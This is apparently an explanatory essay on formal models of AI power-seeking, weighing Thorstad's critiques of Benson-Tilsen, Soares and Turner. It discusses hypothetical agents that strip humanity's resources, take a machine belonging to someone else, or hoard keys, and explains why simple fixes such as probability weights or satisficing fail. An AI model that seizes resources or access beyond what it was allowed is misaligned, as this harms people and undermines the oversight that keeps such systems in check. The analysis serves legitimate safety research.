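Copying also doesn't guarantee a proportional share when the sides fight. If humans hold 90 units of arms and the rival holds 10, the ratio formula with *m* = 1 gives the humans a 90 per cent chance of winning, which matches their share of arms. With *m* = 2 their chance rises to about 99 per cent, and with *m* = 1/2 it falls to 75 per cent. When *m* = 1/2, a small group gains by starting a war, even if everyone has the same weapons and knows how to use them.

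## Judging what the models say about real AI agents

The models show what a perfect planner would do with steel, harvesters or arms. Whether a real AI system would do the same depends on its goals and on how closely its planning resembles the perfect planner's. How well the models support a conclusion about real systems also depends on how strong that conclusion is.

### Three claims of increasing strength

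Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about power-seeking often run together:

1. **Goal realization.** Certain things, such as money or energy, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

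Bostrom argues that if something would help agents achieve their goals, they are likely to pursue it. Thorstad doubts this inference because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, but few commit robbery for it, and almost nobody seeks control over humanity.

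Resource models best support the claim that resources help agents achieve their goals. In the base model, extra resources never hurt an agent, and they help whenever they make a better plan possible.

The theorems about taking resources apply to goal pursuit, but only for one goal at a time. They can allow for Thorstad's scruples, because a utility function can include everything an agent cares about. If he values obeying the law more than anything he could do with the money, the condition of Theorem 3 fails and he does not rob the bank.

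None of the theorems shows that an agent would pursue its goal to a catastrophic degree, since an agent that picks one apple already fits their conclusions. The Bit Universe comes closest, because its agent strips a region of nearly all its bits. But that agent has a particular kind of goal, and nobody in its world resists it.

How much an agent takes can depend on its tools. Suppose people live in a region with 1,000 units of a resource and need 200 of them to keep running their own affairs. An agent that is indifferent to them gets *b* units of output from each unit it takes. Each unit is harder to reach than the last, and taking the *k*th one uses up *k*/500 units of output. The agent stops when the next unit would use up more output than it yields, which happens after about 500 × *b* units. With *b* = 1, it takes 500 and leaves people 500, which is more than they need. If a new machine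 doubles the yield, the agent takes all 1,000 and leaves people with nothing, even though its goal hasn't changed.

The word "disempower" also needs a definition. Thorstad draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three senses. AI agents *dominate* people if they hold illegitimate power over them, *incapacitate* people if they leave them unable to build a flourishing life, and *disenfranchise* people if they leave them unable to influence the decisions that shape civilization. A model that counts resources bears most directly on incapacitation. It can miss disenfranchisement, because an agent could leave people everything they own and still make all the important decisions.

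### Where Thorstad's version differs from the original

Thorstad bases his criticisms of Benson-Tilsen and Soares on his own restatement of their model, which differs from the original in ways that affect the argument.

Thorstad's version adds up utility over time, while the original counts only the final state, so the two agents can choose differently even about permanent changes. Suppose an agent values a standing orchard at 1 and a finished bridge at 3, and can finish the bridge four steps after felling the orchard for timber. The original agent fells the trees if it has time to finish the bridge, because 3 is more than 1. Thorstad's agent loses 1 at every step after the felling and gains 3 per step once the bridge is finished. Over T steps it loses T and gains 3(T − 4), so it fells the trees only if T is greater than 6. Over a long enough period the two agents agree about permanent changes,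 but not about temporary ones such as the garden dug up for clay.

Thorstad's Bit Universe also differs from the original. In the original, the agent can burn a worthless 0 to turn another 0 into a 1, so it can gain without destroying anything it values. In Thorstad's version only 1s yield energy, so the agent has to burn an old 1 for every new one and can only move 1s from regions it cares about less to regions it cares about more. This makes the example look as if it is only about taking from one region to benefit another, and he goes on to criticise it on those terms. The original also includes something closer to production.

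### Five challenges to the regional model

Thorstad's 2024 paper raises five challenges to theorems about power-seeking and applies all of them to this model.

He calls one of them *premise shifting*. He reads Benson-Tilsen and Soares as showing that a superintelligent agent will probably have some option that drains the humans' region to benefit other regions, and that it will prefer to take. He finds this neither surprising nor threatening, since most actors sometimes should move resources from one place to another. It would be alarming if the option drained enough to disempower humanity, but the theorems don't show that. A defender can reply that predicting what an agent will take requires knowing how it handles such trade-offs, and that Benson-Tilsen and Soares claimed only a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis. This defends the theorems but leaves open how much the agent would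 drain. A modeller has to work that out from the resources that actions produce and consume, as in the region with 1,000 units.

The *wise fool problem* is that the agent seems clever enough to overpower humanity and yet too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal suggests an answer. An agent might understand every argument against stripping a region and still have no goal that those arguments bear on. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect such a sophisticated agent to have such crude preferences. That is a fair question about the Bit Universe, where the agent only counts 1s, but it has less force against the general model, where a region's utility can be as complicated a function of its state as the modeller likes. Thorstad also complains that the theorems borrow from simple reinforcement learning,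 in which a system learns from rewards. The regional model contains no learning, and its questionable simplification is instead that the agent plans perfectly.

Thorstad's third complaint is that the model includes no assumptions about the agent's designers. In the Bit Universe, the weight on each region is given as part of the agent. He thinks human designers would naturally give the humans' region a large weight, and could easily do so. The agent would then bring resources into that region instead of taking them out.

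The original Bit Universe suggests why this might not be enough. Suppose the humans want their region to keep the pattern 101, and the designers give the region a weight of 10. The agent burns a bit elsewhere to turn the pattern into 111, because its goal counts 1s. With a larger weight, the agent would care more about the region but still want 1s there. The designers would need to give it the right goal for the region, and the model can't show how hard that is. Thorstad is right that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't support their claim that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

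He also doubts that the threat is *durable*, meaning that designers couldn't easily fix it. He lists several possible fixes, and the model can test some of them:

- **Bounded utility** makes no difference by itself. Each region has finitely many states, so utility in the base model already has an upper bound, and the agent strips regions anyway. A bound protects a region only if the agent can reach it without that region's resources.
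- **Risk aversion** makes no difference either, because the base model has no chance events.
- **A ban on taking anything from the humans' region** works in the model, where regions affect one another only through the agent's stock. In a world where smoke drifts, an agent could obey the ban and still ruin the region.

Thorstad's most specific suggestion is that the agent estimate the probability *p* that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by *p* or *p*². Suppose leaving a region alone is worth 20 and has *p* = 1, while stripping it is worth 50 and has *p* = 0.1. Multiplying by *p* gives 20 and 5, so the agent leaves the region alone. If better machines raise the value of stripping it to 500, the products are 20 and 50, and the agent strips it. With *p*², the agent would still leave the region alone at 500, but would strip it at 5,000.

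The rule also backfires when utilities are negative, as they might be for an agent that wants to minimise delays. If leaving the region alone is worth −20 and stripping it is worth −50, multiplying by *p* gives −20 and −5, so the agent now prefers to strip the region.

Thorstad proposes instead that the agent ignore any act for which *p* is below some threshold. This avoids both faults, but it depends on good estimates. If a planner considers a million harmful plans and wrongly approves one in 10,000, it still has 100 harmful plans to choose from.

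Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a similar worry about *satisficing*, the proposal that an agent accept any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. A plan to build a powerful agent to do the job would surely qualify. These examples show only that some simple fixes fail in simple models, so Thorstad can fairly ask anyone who claims a lasting threat to argue that every fix fails.

The remaining challenge is *amorality*. Thorstad points to evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, and argues that we can't just assume a superintelligent agent would lack moral understanding or motivation. The usual reply is that understanding a moral reason doesn't guarantee acting on it. In the model, the strength of the motive also matters. A concern for the orchard worth 30 was enough to protect it in the earlier example, but if a picking machine let the agent feed 200 households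 instead of 50, the concern would have to be worth 180. A moral motive that restrains an agent with a ladder may therefore fail to restrain the same agent with a machine. The force of a strict rule against taking the apples would not depend on how many households the agent could feed.

### What Thorstad's 2026 paper adds

In June 2026 Thorstad returned to the subject with a paper that focuses on the model in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. It also examines what he calls the *argument from misalignment*, an informal argument that people will soon deploy AI agents with undesirable goals and that such agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

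Thorstad grants that some misalignment is likely, but misalignment can be as minor as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A threat to humanity would require something far worse, and he describes two forms it might take. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent considers some kind of human disempowerment much less bad than it is. In *rapid swamping*, the agent can achieve so much of something else it values that this outweighs the disvalue it assigns to the disempowerment.

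Underweighting and swamping both have close counterparts in Theorem 3, which applies when what an agent gains elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region. Underweighting makes the possible loss too small, and swamping makes the gain too large. Better technology can cause swamping without any change in the agent's values, as the picking machine did. A system whose goals were safe when it had few tools may therefore need to be checked again when it gets more tools.

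The paper's other new argument concerns results about "most" goals, which count the ways of rearranging an agent's utilities among outcomes. Thorstad calls such rearrangements *motivationally inert*. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it would hardly make him more likely to commit a crime.

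This argument applies to counts across random goals, but not to the regional theorems, which keep one utility function fixed. In the steel example, 71 per cent of agents wanted more steel, but we can't predict anything about real systems from that figure unless training produces goals in a similar way. The best reply is that training may leave some of a system's preferences undetermined, particularly about situations it never encountered. Rearranging only those preferences is more reasonable than rearranging all of them, but identifying them still requires evidence about training.

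Thorstad also uses an example called Dreamland to show how easily such counts can change. He replaces the single state in which an agent has shut down with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem now implies that most goals favour going there. Either designers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

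### From a perfect planner to a trained system

No practical system plans perfectly, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that their results are still relevant to one that comes close. They think that if a perfect planner would strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximate planner would very probably do the same, provided it could work out how.

They compare this to playing chess against a much stronger program. One can be confident that the program will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison works only if the program is much stronger, because when players are well matched, one can't predict the result either. The model is therefore most informative about systems that greatly outclass whoever is trying to stop them, and least informative about systems that often fail at long tasks.

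The model's agent is not part of its world and already plans perfectly, so the model may understate a real system's reasons to acquire hardware. It also leaves out the risk that trying to acquire hardware will lead people to shut the system down.

Alexander Turner, who led the work on POWER, judged his own results more harshly. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal introduction to the theorems. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of model that POWER uses.) He still thought the post's narrow technical claims were correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. In his later view, rewards shape a system's internal workings rather than specify a goal that the system adopts, so the best possible plan for collecting reward may be a poor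 guide to what a trained system will do.

Turner also took back his side of an earlier online debate. A critic had told him that it was misguided to think about optimal policies (the best possible rules for choosing actions), because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and take infinite computing power to find. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that he had been very wrong and that the mistake had made his work much less useful. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about systems that plan using goals they represent internally.

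Despite Turner's criticism, resource models still apply under the same condition, which is that the system has goals about the state of the world and searches for plans to achieve them. It doesn't matter how training produced those goals, but training a system with rewards isn't enough by itself to make the models apply.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* also objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent's utility depends on resources. Taken literally, the objection is wrong, because utility in their model depends only on the states of regions. But the modeller does decide which resources each action requires, and therefore whether resources help the agent get what it wants. Applying the model to a real system requires evidence for that choice.

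### Taking more than a plan requires

A system can also gather too much without planning to. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, which learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as possible and went on to deforest new environments.

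The models don't predict what the key collector did, even though it looks like an agent hoarding tools. An agent that wanted open chests would collect keys only until it had enough, and then use them. Training probably gave this agent a liking for keys themselves. Such behaviour could still do harm, and making keys useless for opening chests might not stop it, though that would stop an agent that collected keys in order to open chests.

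Thorstad thinks these examples depend on very simple systems, and that language models are much less likely to go wrong in this way. He tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls "far from the best", by telling it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused, saying that its aim was to reduce suffering. It also called hoarding keys without opening chests inefficient.

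These answers are good evidence that the model could recognise a bad plan when someone described it, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do over a long task, with real tools and nobody asking it to consider the ethics. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plans. He wrote in 2026 that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal came close to being severe enough to cause a catastrophe. Claims like this need rechecking as systems change.

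An experiment can do more than an interview to separate planning from other causes. Suppose a language-model agent has to process 12 files at one per minute, and discovers a second machine that its instructions don't mention. It can spend two minutes setting the machine up, while its own work waits, and then process two files per minute, finishing in 8 minutes instead of 12. The experimenter can then vary one condition at a time. If each file depends on the one before, the second machine is useless. If there are only three files, setting it up would take longer than it saved. In another version, the instructions say that the machine belongs to someone else.

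| Why the agent takes the machine | 12 separate files | Each file depends on the last | Only 3 files | 12 separate files, but someone else's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It plans and cares only about speed | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| It plans and respects ownership | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| It has learned to like access to machines | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it | May take it |

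An experimenter who ran only the first version couldn't tell these explanations apart. An agent may also take the machine because it is acting out a story that the instructions suggest, for instance by telling it to succeed at any cost. Its behaviour would then change with the wording, even if the machine remained just as useful. To show convergence, the experimenter would also have to repeat the test with many different tasks.

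### Checks to run on an argument

Marvin Minsky speculated that a system trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite this to show how obvious Omohundro's claim seems to some people. Seven checks show what the argument needs. For illustration, suppose the search would take one computer 1,000 years and the system already has 100.

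1. **Stock.** What does the system already hold, and what would more of it make possible? Turner's post gives the example of driving to the airport, which is a good start to most long journeys but pointless for someone whose private jet can take off from anywhere. With 100 computers, the system can finish in ten years without taking anything.
2. **Persistence.** Does the resource survive use and waiting? If the computers wear out after five years, the system will be only halfway through the search and will need replacements.
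3. **Rivalry.** Can one unit serve several uses at once? Each computer can search only one part of the problem at a time, but all of them can share a useful intermediate result. If every step of the search depends on the one before, extra computers won't help.
4. **Deadline.** Does the system have time to benefit, and any reason to hurry? Suppose it could build 900 more computers in two years while the first 100 kept working. It would then finish in 2.8 years instead of ten. A system that cares only whether a proof exists in the end has no reason to prefer the faster plan, unless it has a deadline or might not last ten years.
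5. **Range of goals.** Does the argument work for the goals that the system might plausibly have? One proof would satisfy the goal in Minsky's example, although the system might want to keep checking it. A system that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would never have enough computers.
6. **Cost of taking.** Is taking better than the best alternative, after subtracting the effort, the resistance and the damage to anything the system values? Consuming the Earth has to be better than renting a data centre, and not just better than giving up.
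7. **Evidence that the system plans this way.** Does it stop acquiring computers when they are no longer useful, and does it start again when they are? If nobody has tested this, the argument describes what a perfect planner would do in the system's place, and the system itself may do something else.
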